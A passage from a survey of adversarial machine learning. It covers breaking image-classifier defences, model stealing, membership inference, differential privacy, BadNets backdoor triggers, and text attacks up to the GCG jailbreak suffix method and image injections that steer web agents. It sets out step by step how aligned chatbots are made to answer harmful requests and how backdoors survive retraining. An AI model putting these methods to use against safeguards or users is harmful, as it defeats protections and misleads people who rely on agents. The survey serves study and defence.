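- **Shattered gradients.** The defence includes a step that has no useful gradient. Rounding each pixel to one of a few levels is an example, since a slight change in the pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. The attacker runs the real defence forwards but treats the rounding as if it did nothing when calculating the gradient. This works because the rounded image is close to the original.
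- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence randomly resizes or changes each image, so the gradient differs every time. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- **Exploding or vanishing gradients.** The defence feeds an image through a network many times in succession, and the gradient becomes extremely large or small along the way. The attacker rewrites the calculation so that it no longer has to pass through the whole chain.

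Simple checks can expose these problems. An attack with no limit on the size of the changes should reach 100% success, because the attacker could replace the whole image with a picture of something else, so a lower rate means the test is flawed. The test is also suspect if a single-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps, or if an attack without access to the model beats one with full access.

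By 2020, most researchers accepted that a defence should be tested with an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of that defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, although many of the original papers had included what they called adaptive attacks. Those evaluations had often adapted an attack to one part of the defence and ignored the others. No single method worked against all thirteen. The attacker had to work out which part of each defence caused the standard attack to fail, then build a simple attack that avoided it.

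Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoAdvExBench* that later analysis showed more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that the attacks used to break such defences often already existed when the defences were published. They blame a focus on benchmark scores over rigorous evaluation and warn that research on language models could repeat the pattern.

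### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues were the first to make adversarial training computationally practical, by creating the altered images with the fast gradient sign method. Their network's error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues later found that when the allowed changes are large, a network trained this way can learn to recognize the narrow set of images the method produces and still have no resistance to PGD.

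They instead expressed the goal as a single formula:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change *δ*, from the set *S* of allowed changes, that causes the largest error on image *x*. In the outer part, the developer chooses the parameters *θ* that make this worst error as small as possible on average (E denotes the average). In practice, the developer uses PGD to alter each batch of training images, updates the network on the altered images, and repeats. If the worst error were close to zero for every image, no allowed change could fool the network. But PGD only estimates the worst error, so a low training error is strong evidence of robustness, not proof.

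On MNIST, a network trained this way classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested. CIFAR-10 was much harder. The table shows the adversarially trained network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each colour value could change by up to 8 out of 255.

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
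| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, built on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, built on an ordinary network | 86.0% |

The same network appears almost completely secure in the last row but is wrong more than half the time in the fourth, so a robustness figure means little unless the attack is specified.

The same design reached 95.2% on unaltered photographs after ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered its accuracy on them by about eight percentage points. This fits the account by Ilyas and colleagues, since adversarial training stops a network from relying on useful but fragile features. Seven steps of PGD add seven gradient calculations to every update, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation. Small networks sometimes learned nothing and gave every image the same label, because separating the classes with a margin around every image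 requires a more complicated boundary. The protection applies mainly to the changes used in training. On MNIST, where the training limit was 0.3 of the brightness range, accuracy dropped sharply when changes went just beyond that limit.

Larger networks and more training data, including synthetic images, have improved the results. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images with the same limit of 8 out of 255, measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Their network classified about 94% of unaltered photographs correctly. Another group reported just over 75% the same year, about the best published result by the end of 2024. Eleven years after the problem was discovered, an attacker could still fool the best networks on about one small photograph in four.

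Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that with more computing power and data, accuracy would level off at about 90%. In a small trial, they found that people's accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the altered photographs no longer clearly show the original object. The highest achievable score on the benchmark may therefore be below 100%, but networks remain well short of it.

### Randomised smoothing

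*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a defense with a mathematical guarantee against every change to the input up to a certain size. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and the defender trains the classifier on noisy images so that it can handle the noise.

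An attacker who shifts the image slightly also shifts the cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds largely overlap. The vote can therefore change only by a limited amount, whatever the classifier does. If the top label has a probability of at least *p*₁ among noisy copies and any other label has at most *p*₂, the result cannot change within a radius of

*R* = (*σ* / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

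where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.

Suppose *σ* is 0.25, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, and 97.7% of the noisy copies are labelled "cat", so no other label has more than 2.3%. These probabilities correspond to 2 and −2 standard deviations. The radius is half of *σ* times the difference between them, or 0.125 × 4 = 0.5. In the worst case, a straight boundary separates the copies labelled "cat" from the rest, and the attacker moves the image directly towards it. The original image is 2 standard deviations, or 0.5, from that boundary, so any smaller shift leaves "cat" with more than half the votes.

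Smoothing's guarantee holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke depended on the attacker failing to find a gradient. The defender estimates the probabilities by sampling, so there is a small chance, which the defender sets in advance, that the certificate is wrong.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correctly classified within a radius of 0.5. Within this small radius, an attacker can change one colour value by half its range, or change every value in a 224 by 224 photograph by about a third of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. More noise gives larger radii but makes images harder to recognize. The smoothed network's accuracy on unaltered photographs was 67% with *σ* at 0.25 and 44% with *σ* at 1, compared with roughly 76% for an ordinary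 network of the same design. Certifying one image took about 100,000 noisy copies.

The guarantee does not cover changes that are small to a person but large in Euclidean distance, such as a sticker or a slight rotation. Schwinn and colleagues add that most certification methods either did not scale to large datasets or needed much more computing, and that a wide gap remains between the level of robustness that certificates guarantee and the level that the best attacks can disprove. Researchers have since applied both smoothing and adversarial training to language models.

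### Automating the attacks

Breaking a defence had been specialist work, and Carlini, Rando and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to test whether language-model agents could do it. They searched nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to one preprint server over ten years and identified 211 varied defences with public code. They could not get most of the code running within a few hours, often because it depended on outdated libraries. This left 51 implementations from 46 papers, to which they added 24 simplified defences from a Google self-study course.

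An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images to alter within the usual limits. It succeeded if the defended model's accuracy on the altered images was less than half its accuracy on the originals. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The researchers then built an agent that followed the steps a specialist would take: get the model to run, make it possible to calculate a gradient, try one step of the fast gradient sign method, and extend that to projected gradient descent (PGD).

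Using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent broke 18 of the 24 simplified defences (75%), but only 13% of the defences in their original code. The paper's text gives the count for the original code as 6 of 51, though a figure caption gives 9. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent broke 54% of the simplified defences and 21% of the originals.

The original code was harder mainly because of engineering problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 original defences to run in the required form and obtained a gradient for 22. It made the single-step attack work on 13 and PGD on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that version did not have. When a defence obfuscated its gradient, the agent could step in the direction it calculated but never worked out how to correct that direction.

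Carlini, Rando and colleagues caution that a success in the benchmark does not prove that a defence is broken, because they may have chosen poor settings for the defence or simplified it. Both models date from early 2025 or before, so their low success rates are an outdated measure of what agents can do. Each attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about 51 cents, so a developer could easily afford to run one before publishing a defence.

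## 2016–2020: Prediction services and borrowed models

Training a large neural network took more computing power than most companies owned. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) reports that the price of renting an Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors reached its maximum of $144 an hour two days before that year's submission deadline for the field's largest conference. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller firm, BigML, therefore sold machine learning as a service. A customer uploaded records, the provider trained a model on them, and the model answered queries over the internet. Google and BigML let customers charge other people for those queries. Developers who needed an image classifier often downloaded someone else's trained model and retrained only its last layers.

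Anyone can run as many test inputs through a prediction service as they are willing to pay for, whereas Lowd and Meek's spammer had to use trickery to test messages. Companies that download models also have to trust whoever trained them.

### Solving for the weights

Lowd and Meek assumed that an attacker sees only whether a message is classified as spam. Most of the commercial services also returned a confidence value, which Amazon reported to 16 significant digits. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used these values to calculate the models' parameters.

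The simplest case is logistic regression, which every service they reviewed offered. Like the linear spam filter, it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It then converts the total *s* into a probability *p*. With two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and a constant *b*, the formulas are

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*  and  *p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Anyone who knows *p* can recover *s* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The attacker chose *x*₁ and *x*₂, so each answer gives one linear equation in the three unknowns *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b*, and three queries are enough to find them.

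Suppose a service predicts whether a loan applicant will repay, based on income and debt, each on a scale where 0 is average.

| Income | Debt | Probability returned | *s* | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 62.2% | 0.5 | *b* = 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 92.4% | 2.5 | *w*₁ + *b* = 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 81.8% | 1.5 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* = 1.5 |

Subtracting each equation from the next gives *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = −1. The attacker can then compute the answer to any further query without using the service. For example, an applicant with average income and a debt of 2 has a total of −1.5 and an 18.2% chance of repaying.

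Copying a model with *d* features takes *d* + 1 queries, regardless of how many records it was trained on. On the public datasets that Tramèr and colleagues used, copying took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

Multiclass models and neural networks produce nonlinear equations, so the attacker fits a copy to the answers, much as a developer trains a model. Decision trees need a different method. A tree sorts each input into one of a fixed number of end points, and the confidence value often identifies which one. The attacker can then find where the tree branches by changing one feature at a time. Tramèr and colleagues copied a credit-scoring tree from BigML with 1,150 queries in under eleven minutes. Copying an income model on Amazon took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents, including the queries needed to work out how Amazon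 processed the raw inputs. They attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts.

An obvious defence is to return the label alone. The table shows what that did to the average number of queries.

| Model | Queries with confidence values | Queries with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 (exact copy) | 2,050 (near-exact copy, by Lowd and Meek's method) |
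| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 (exact copy) | 26,000 (over 99.9% agreement) |
| Small neural network | 5,410 (over 99.9% agreement) | 108,200 (about 99% agreement on test data) |

At Google's minimum price of 50 cents per 1,000 queries, hiding the confidence raises the cost of copying the two-class model from about 2 cents to about a dollar, which would not stop anyone who wanted to evade a fraud detector. Copying the network would cost about $54, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that this would still be cheaper than paying for predictions. Rounding the confidence was a weaker defense. Four or five decimal places made no difference to the attack on models with several classes, and even with two decimal places the attack did much better than one that used only labels.

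A copied model can also reveal training data. Certain models store some of their training examples and compare each new input with them, so solving for the parameters also recovers those examples. Tramèr and colleagues extracted recognizable handwritten digits from such a model, but none of the services they studied offered that type.

### A filter copied from its bounce messages

Spam filters often write their scores into the headers of the messages they deliver, where the recipient's software can use them. The sender doesn't normally see these headers. But Proofpoint's Email Protection could forward a message for a non-existent address to the customer's mail server, which returned it to the sender with the scores still attached. An attacker could therefore collect a score for each message by sending it to a made-up address.

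The researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers copied this filter by training their own model on such scores. According to NIST's official entry for the vulnerability, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an attacker could use insights from the copy to write messages that receive better scores. Graham-Cumming had thought that spammers could easily be denied such feedback, but this mail system supplied it.

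Proofpoint disputed how useful the copy was. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the company rated the severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. It said that the copied score was an intermediate value in an engine that handled only spam, that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that the vast majority of customers also used a newer engine that adjusts to each recipient in real time. The response gives no test results to support these points, but they are plausible, since Lowd and Meek had also found that frequent retraining undid their attack. They don't change the fact that an outsider could make the copy. Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail for invalid addresses before it reached their own servers, and gave them the option of removing the scores from the headers.

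### Was this record in the training data?

A model's answers can also reveal whose records it was trained on. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set also learns that person's diagnosis. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) developed an attack that makes this inference using only queries to the model, described in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*.

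Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, but the attacker does not know how much more confident to expect this particular model to be. The solution is to build imitations, called shadow models, whose training records the attacker does know:

1. The attacker collects records similar to those behind the target model. If none are available, the attacker can start with a random record and keep changing it until the target classifies it confidently.
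2. The attacker trains several shadow models on these records, using the same commercial service that trained the target.
3. The attacker queries each shadow model with records from its training set and with an equal number of others, and marks each answer "in" or "out".
4. From these marked answers, the attacker trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart.
5. The attacker queries the target with the record in question and gives the answer to this classifier.

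Shokri and colleagues tried this attack on models that Google's service had trained on 10,000 shopping histories to group customers by purchasing style. Half of the records they tested were in the training set, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the table, precision is how often the attack was right when it labeled a record a member of the training set.

| Groups of customers | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Precision of the attack |
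|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| 20 | 100% | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| 50 | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |

The gap between the two accuracy columns measures overfitting, where a model learns details of its training records that do not hold for other records. The attack improves as the gap widens, but the number of groups also rises, and a model with more groups gives the attacker more numbers to use. Overfitting does not fully explain the leakage either. One of Amazon's models had a wider gap (100% against 50.4%) than Google's model on the same data, yet leaked less. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) made the connection between overfitting and leakage mathematically precise in many settings, and showed that a dishonest training program could use the model's structure to build in such a leak.

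Later work reduced the computation the attack required. Shokri and colleagues had used between 10 and 100 shadow models, but *ML-Leaks* (2018) found that a single one worked about as well.

Returning only a label was again a partial defence, reducing the attack's accuracy from 92% to 66% in a test on a neural network trained on the shopping data. A better defence was regularisation, which penalises large parameters during training so that the model fits its training records less closely. A moderate penalty cut the attack's accuracy to 77% and raised the model's accuracy on new records from 66% to 72%. A penalty ten times as large cut the attack's accuracy to 53%, close to guessing, but the model's accuracy fell to 63%.

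### Counting false accusations

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that average accuracy is the wrong way to judge these attacks, because it does not show whether an attacker can be sure about anyone. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 members of a training set and 1,000 non-members. One attack flags 600 members and 400 non-members, so it is 60% accurate, but only 60% of its flags are correct. Another flags 50 members and one non-member. Its accuracy is about 52%, barely better than guessing, but 98% of its flags are correct, so it reveals with high confidence that those 50 people were in the training set.

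Carlini and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the share of members an attack flags (the true-positive rate) when it flags no more than 0.1% of non-members (the false-positive rate). The second attack scores 5% by this measure, and most earlier attacks performed poorly.

Their likelihood ratio attack was ten times as powerful as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) explains that early attacks applied one threshold to every record, although some records are easy for any model. A model may assign 99% confidence to a clear photograph of a cat that it was never trained on. The likelihood ratio attack instead estimates how confident models usually are about each record, both when they were trained on it and when they weren't. It converts each confidence *p* into ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the same quantity that Tramèr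 and colleagues solved for, because these values roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker then compares how probable the target model's answer is under the two curves.

Researchers have widely adopted the standard, which *LeakBoost* (2026) calls a convention. But real training sets usually contain only a small share of the people an attacker might test, so false positives make an attack's flags even less reliable. If there were 9,000 non-members instead of 1,000, the second attack above would wrongly flag about nine of them, and only 85% of its flags would be correct. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) recalculated published results assuming that 10% of the tested records are members. Only 16 of 61 combinations of attack and dataset reached 95% precision. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic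 Assumptions* (2026), the likelihood ratio attack's success depends strongly on how much larger a model's error is on test data than on training data, so a developer can estimate the risk without running an attack.

### Differential privacy

Regularisation reduces leakage by an amount that nobody can state in advance. Differential privacy gives a guarantee. It requires the training procedure to include randomness, and then limits how much any one record can change the probabilities of the possible results. A procedure *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible results,

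Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

A small *ε* means strong privacy, and *δ* is a small allowance for failure, preferably less than one divided by the number of records.

The definition limits membership inference directly. Let *S* be all the models that would lead an attacker to say "member", let *D* contain the record and let *D*′ lack it. The attack's true-positive rate is then at most e^*ε* times its false-positive rate, plus *δ*. With *ε* at 0.1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack can catch only about 0.11% of members. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) likewise gives an *ε* of 0.1 as a setting that rules out any accurate attack. With *ε* at 2, the limit is about 0.74%. With *ε* at 8, e^*ε* is nearly 3,000 and the limit allows almost any success rate, though a real attack may do much worse.

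Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, showed how to train neural networks under this definition. Ordinary training takes a random group of examples, calculates for each one how the parameters should change to reduce the error (its gradient), averages the gradients, and moves the parameters accordingly. The private version adds two operations:

- **Clipping.** If an example's gradient is longer than a limit *C*, the program shrinks it to length *C*. With a limit of 4, a gradient of length 10 becomes 4 and one of length 3 stays as it is. This caps the influence of any one example.
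- **Noise.** The program adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients, in proportion to *C*, before averaging. The noise hides whether any one example contributed.

Every step uses up some privacy, so the program also keeps a running total. One of Abadi and colleagues' main contributions was a more exact way to calculate this total. For one setting with 100 passes through the data, it gave an *ε* of 1.26, where the best previous method gave 9.34 for the same training.

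The noise costs accuracy. In the table, *δ* is 1 in 100,000.

| | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 98.3% | about 80% |
| *ε* = 8 | 97% | 73% |
| *ε* = 4 | – | 70% |
| *ε* = 2 | 95% | 67% |
| *ε* = 0.5 | 90% | – |

Abadi and colleagues called the loss of accuracy manageable, but at *ε* = 2 their private network misclassified about three times as many digits as the ordinary one. Their CIFAR-10 results also depended on layers they had already trained without privacy on a similar set of photographs, which they treated as public. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that private training still often lowers accuracy noticeably, especially at small *ε*, and can amplify a model's existing biases.

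Differential privacy also does not prevent model extraction, because it protects the training records and not the parameters. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a procedure that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. This procedure is perfectly private, but an attacker can still solve for the weights.

### A yellow note on a stop sign

The customer of a training service faces a different risk, because the trainer may be dishonest. Gu and colleagues assumed a customer who specifies the network's design and accepts the trained model only if it does well on test images that the trainer has never seen. They showed that the trainer can still plant a backdoor by copying some training images, adding a trigger and a false label to each copy, and including the copies in the training data. The customer's check does not detect the backdoor because the test images contain no trigger.

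Gu and colleagues trained networks to mistake one handwritten digit for another whenever a single bright pixel appeared in a corner of the image that is otherwise always dark. The error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the trigger failed at most 0.09% of the time.

Gu and colleagues then tested triggers the size of a Post-it note on a detector of American road signs trained on 8,612 images. A yellow square made the network classify 90.3% of stop signs as speed limit signs, while its accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without triggers. Pictures of a bomb and a flower worked on 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs. With the bomb, however, the network's accuracy on ordinary speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a customer who checked each class separately might notice. They also stuck a real yellow note on a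 stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence, though one photograph is weak evidence that the attack would work reliably on the road.

Eykholt and colleagues had to design their stop-sign stickers to exploit weaknesses that an honestly trained network already had, but a dishonest trainer can choose any trigger, including one that nobody would find suspicious.

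Many developers retrain a downloaded network for a new task. Gu and colleagues tested whether this removes a backdoor by adapting networks trained on American signs to recognise Swedish ones. They kept the early layers, which detect shapes and colours, and retrained the last three layers from scratch on clean images of Swedish signs. The table shows accuracy on signs with and without the yellow square.

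| Network | Ordinary signs | Signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| American, honest | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| American, backdoored to give random wrong labels | 86.4% | 1.3% |
| Swedish, retrained from an honest network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Swedish, retrained from a backdoored network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| The same, with the backdoor strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| The same, with the backdoor strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

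The backdoor survived retraining in a weaker form. The trigger had made the American network almost always wrong, and it lowered the Swedish network's accuracy by about 13 percentage points. The backdoor persisted because some units in the early layers, which the developer had not changed, responded only to the trigger. An attacker could strengthen the effect before publishing the network by multiplying the weights that feed these units. Multiplying them by 20 left accuracy on ordinary signs about four points below that of a clean network, which a developer without a clean network to compare might not notice.

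Gu and colleagues also examined the Caffe Model Zoo, the most popular source of such networks. It listed 39 models on a wiki page that an attacker could edit to add a model or redirect a link. Each listing was supposed to include a hash, a short code that is calculated from the model file and changes if the file is altered. Caffe's download program checked the hash, but people who downloaded a file by hand might not. One model's hash did not match its file, probably because the owner had updated the file and forgotten the hash. That listing had 49 stars and 24 comments, but no comment mentioned the mismatch. Another 22 listings had no hash.

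Gu and colleagues recommended that such collections require digital signatures, as software distributors do. A signature shows who published a model and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not reveal a backdoor that the publisher planted before signing.

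## 2018–2025: Adversarial text, from classifiers to chatbots

An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly in the direction given by the gradient, but can't change text this way. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. The attacker can calculate which way to shift the embedding of "good", but the result usually matches no token, so nobody can type it. The attacker therefore has to replace whole tokens. Each replacement changes the embedding by a large amount, and the gradient is reliable only for small changes.

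Researchers got around this by using the gradient to guess which replacements might work, then testing them on the model. They first used this method to fool news classifiers, later to write useful prompts, and by 2023 to get chatbots to answer requests their developers had trained them to refuse.

### One gradient for every possible swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a neural network that sorted news stories into four subjects. One of the team was Daniel Lowd, who had helped to devise the good-word attacks on spam filters. The network read one character at a time and represented each as a row of switches, one for every character in the alphabet, with a single switch on. Replacing the letter *a* with *b* turns one switch off and another on. The estimated effect of the swap on the error *J* is the gradient for *b* minus the gradient for *a*:

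∂*J*/∂*x*_b − ∂*J*/∂*x*_a

If the gradient is 0.2 for the current letter and 0.9 for its replacement, the swap should raise the error by about 0.7. One gradient calculation gives this estimate for every letter at every position. With an alphabet of 70 characters, testing each swap separately in a 200-character story would take almost 14,000 runs of the classifier. To combine several swaps, the attack keeps the ten best partial solutions and recalculates the gradient after each change.

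When allowed to change up to 10% of a story's characters, the attack fooled the classifier on 98.2% of stories. Changing one letter of "mood" made the classifier move a report on a South African township's anniversary from world news to science. The changes had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy at sorting the stories fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.

Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate to 69.3%. It also lowered the classifier's error on ordinary stories from 8.3% to 7.7%, whereas adversarially trained image classifiers usually lose accuracy. The classifier remained vulnerable partly because Ebrahimi and colleagues, to save computation, trained it against a faster, weaker version of the attack than the one they tested.

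Swapping words was much harder, because replacing "good" with "bad" changes a film review's meaning and should change its label. When the attack could use only words of similar meaning and the same part of speech, it fooled a sentiment classifier on 41 reviews, or 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

### One phrase for every input

HotFlip altered each text separately. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short string that would work in front of any text. They averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs, used it to choose replacement tokens for the string, and repeated this with new batches. Once someone finds such a string, others can copy it without access to the model.

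Wallace and colleagues cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% by adding three words. They also attacked models that classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A trigger word they found using two of these models cut a third model's accuracy on sentences that did follow from 90.9% to 0.5%. The word was a common negative, and negatives were a strong sign of contradiction in the training data. The models had learned this shortcut and applied it regardless of the rest of the sentence.

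The same search worked on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that generates text. GPT-2 did not assign a label that an attack could change, and no trigger could force one particular sentence after every possible user input. The researchers therefore searched for a trigger that made a set of 30 racist sentences more likely. With the resulting six tokens in front, 63 of 100 samples contained an explicitly racist statement. The same trigger produced such statements in 58% of samples from a version of GPT-2 three times as large. The attack did not have to overcome any safeguards learned in training, because GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse requests.

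The same search that finds adversarial text can also find prompts that get better answers. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) turned sentiment analysis into a fill-in-the-blank exercise and searched for the words to put between the review and the blank. The language model RoBERTa reached 91.4% accuracy with the resulting prompt, a string of unrelated words, compared with 85.2% with one written by hand. Models evidently respond to patterns that people would not think to write, which helps to explain why later attack strings look like gibberish.

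### Were the chatbots robust or the attacks weak?

By 2023, developers were training chatbots to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, which they called alignment. Users got around this training with handwritten jailbreaks, but automatic searches for text that would do the same mostly failed. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested two existing search methods, which changed up to 30 tokens in a conversation to make a model produce a toxic phrase. The better method succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2 and 61% on LLaMA, a model without alignment training. On Vicuna, an aligned model built from LLaMA, it succeeded at most 8% of the time.

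To find out whether Vicuna was robust, Carlini and colleagues tested the search methods on problems they knew to have a solution. GPT-2, for example, almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but a few unusual words placed earlier will make it produce something else. The researchers found such cases by brute force, trying up to a million short sequences, and then tested whether each method could find any sequence with the same effect. The better method solved 11.1% of the problems, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens, so its failure on Vicuna was weak evidence that Vicuna was safe. The brute-force tests used only GPT-2 because they would have taken too much computation on larger models.

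Images gave a much clearer result. Some chatbots accept pictures, which a second network converts into embeddings for the language model. An attacker can change pixel values in small steps, so projected gradient descent, the standard attack on image classifiers, applies directly. Carlini and colleagues adjusted a picture until the model was likely to begin its reply with a chosen harmful phrase, and the model then continued with more harmful text. The attack worked every time on all four open models they tested. LLaVA needed changes only a fifth to a third as large as the other models did.

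The experiment did not limit how much a picture could change, and it counted a reply as toxic if it contained a listed word. One attacked chatbot swore and then said it was joking. The experiment still showed that some embeddings could make an aligned model misbehave, and Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would find text with the same effect.

### Making a chatbot begin with agreement

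Zou, Wang and colleagues, including Carlini and Nasr, published such a search a month later in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The attacker adds a suffix to a harmful request, and the search looks for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing and restating the request. The search does not specify the rest of the answer, because there are many ways to answer a request and a model that has begun to comply usually continues.

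The search minimizes

−log *p*(opening | prompt)

where *p* is the product of the probabilities of the opening's tokens, each given the ones before it. Suppose the opening has three tokens, to which the chatbot assigns probabilities of 1%, 50% and 90%. The product is 0.45%, so the quantity to minimize is 5.4. A suffix that raises the first probability to 80% raises the product to 36% and brings the quantity down to 1.0. Aiming for the first token alone would not be enough, since a suffix could achieve that by getting the model to drop the request and agree to something harmless.

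The method, called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), works as follows:

1. Add 20 placeholder tokens after the request.
2. Calculate the gradient at all 20 positions and list the 256 most promising replacements for each, or 5,120 in total.
3. Choose 512 of these at random and run the model on each resulting prompt.
4. Keep the prompt with the lowest score and return to step 2, up to 500 times.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes, of which the search tests 256,000. To find a suffix that works for many requests, Zou and colleagues combined the gradients from 25 requests, adding each new request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. AutoPrompt differs mainly in step 3, where it picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. This difference mattered a great deal on Meta's Llama 2, where GCG's suffix succeeded on 84% of 100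 further requests, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt's. On Vicuna, both succeeded 98% of the time.

GCG needs the model's parameters to calculate gradients, so it can't search directly on commercial chatbots. Zou and colleagues therefore built suffixes on open models and tried them on closed ones. The table shows the share of 388 harmful requests that each chatbot answered.

| Chatbot | Request alone | Best single suffix | At least one of several suffixes |
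|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The suffixes transferred best to GPT-3.5, and Zou and colleagues suspected this was because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. This fits the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that networks trained on similar data come to rely on similar features. As the search ran longer on the open models, the suffix kept fitting them better, but its transfer to other models improved only up to a point and then declined.

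These rates should be read with some caution. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which used the same scoring method, counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of about thirty listed phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal". This method could count a rambling reply as a success and miss a harmful reply that used the word "illegal". The suffix was also not always what made an attack succeed. When a suffix failed on GPT-3.5, one researcher spent up to 30 seconds rewording the request, and nearly all of the remaining requests then succeeded.

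None of the commercial models in the table is current, so their results do not provide an estimate for the chatbots of 2025 and 2026. The attack still faces two obstacles. An attacker can reach a closed model only through transfer, which almost completely failed on Claude 2 even in 2023. The suffixes are also strings of unrelated fragments, which a filter may be able to detect. The first obstacle disappears if the model is open, and the second if the developer runs no filter. Zou and colleagues were pessimistic about repairing the models themselves, noting that developers almost never used the best defences against altered images because these required too much computation and reduced accuracy too much.

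### Images that steer a browser

A web agent takes a screenshot of a page, passes it to a model that can read images, and carries out the action the model chooses, such as a click. Whoever wrote the page controls much of the screenshot. Gradient attacks still work very well against such agents when they use open models from 2024 and 2025.

In *EnvInjection*, later renamed *WebInject*, Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who runs a website or has broken into it. The attacker changes the page's colours by at most 16 steps out of 255 so that an agent looking at it will click on a chosen spot. The page looks normal to visitors because the altered picture sits beneath the original buttons, which are transparent but still work.

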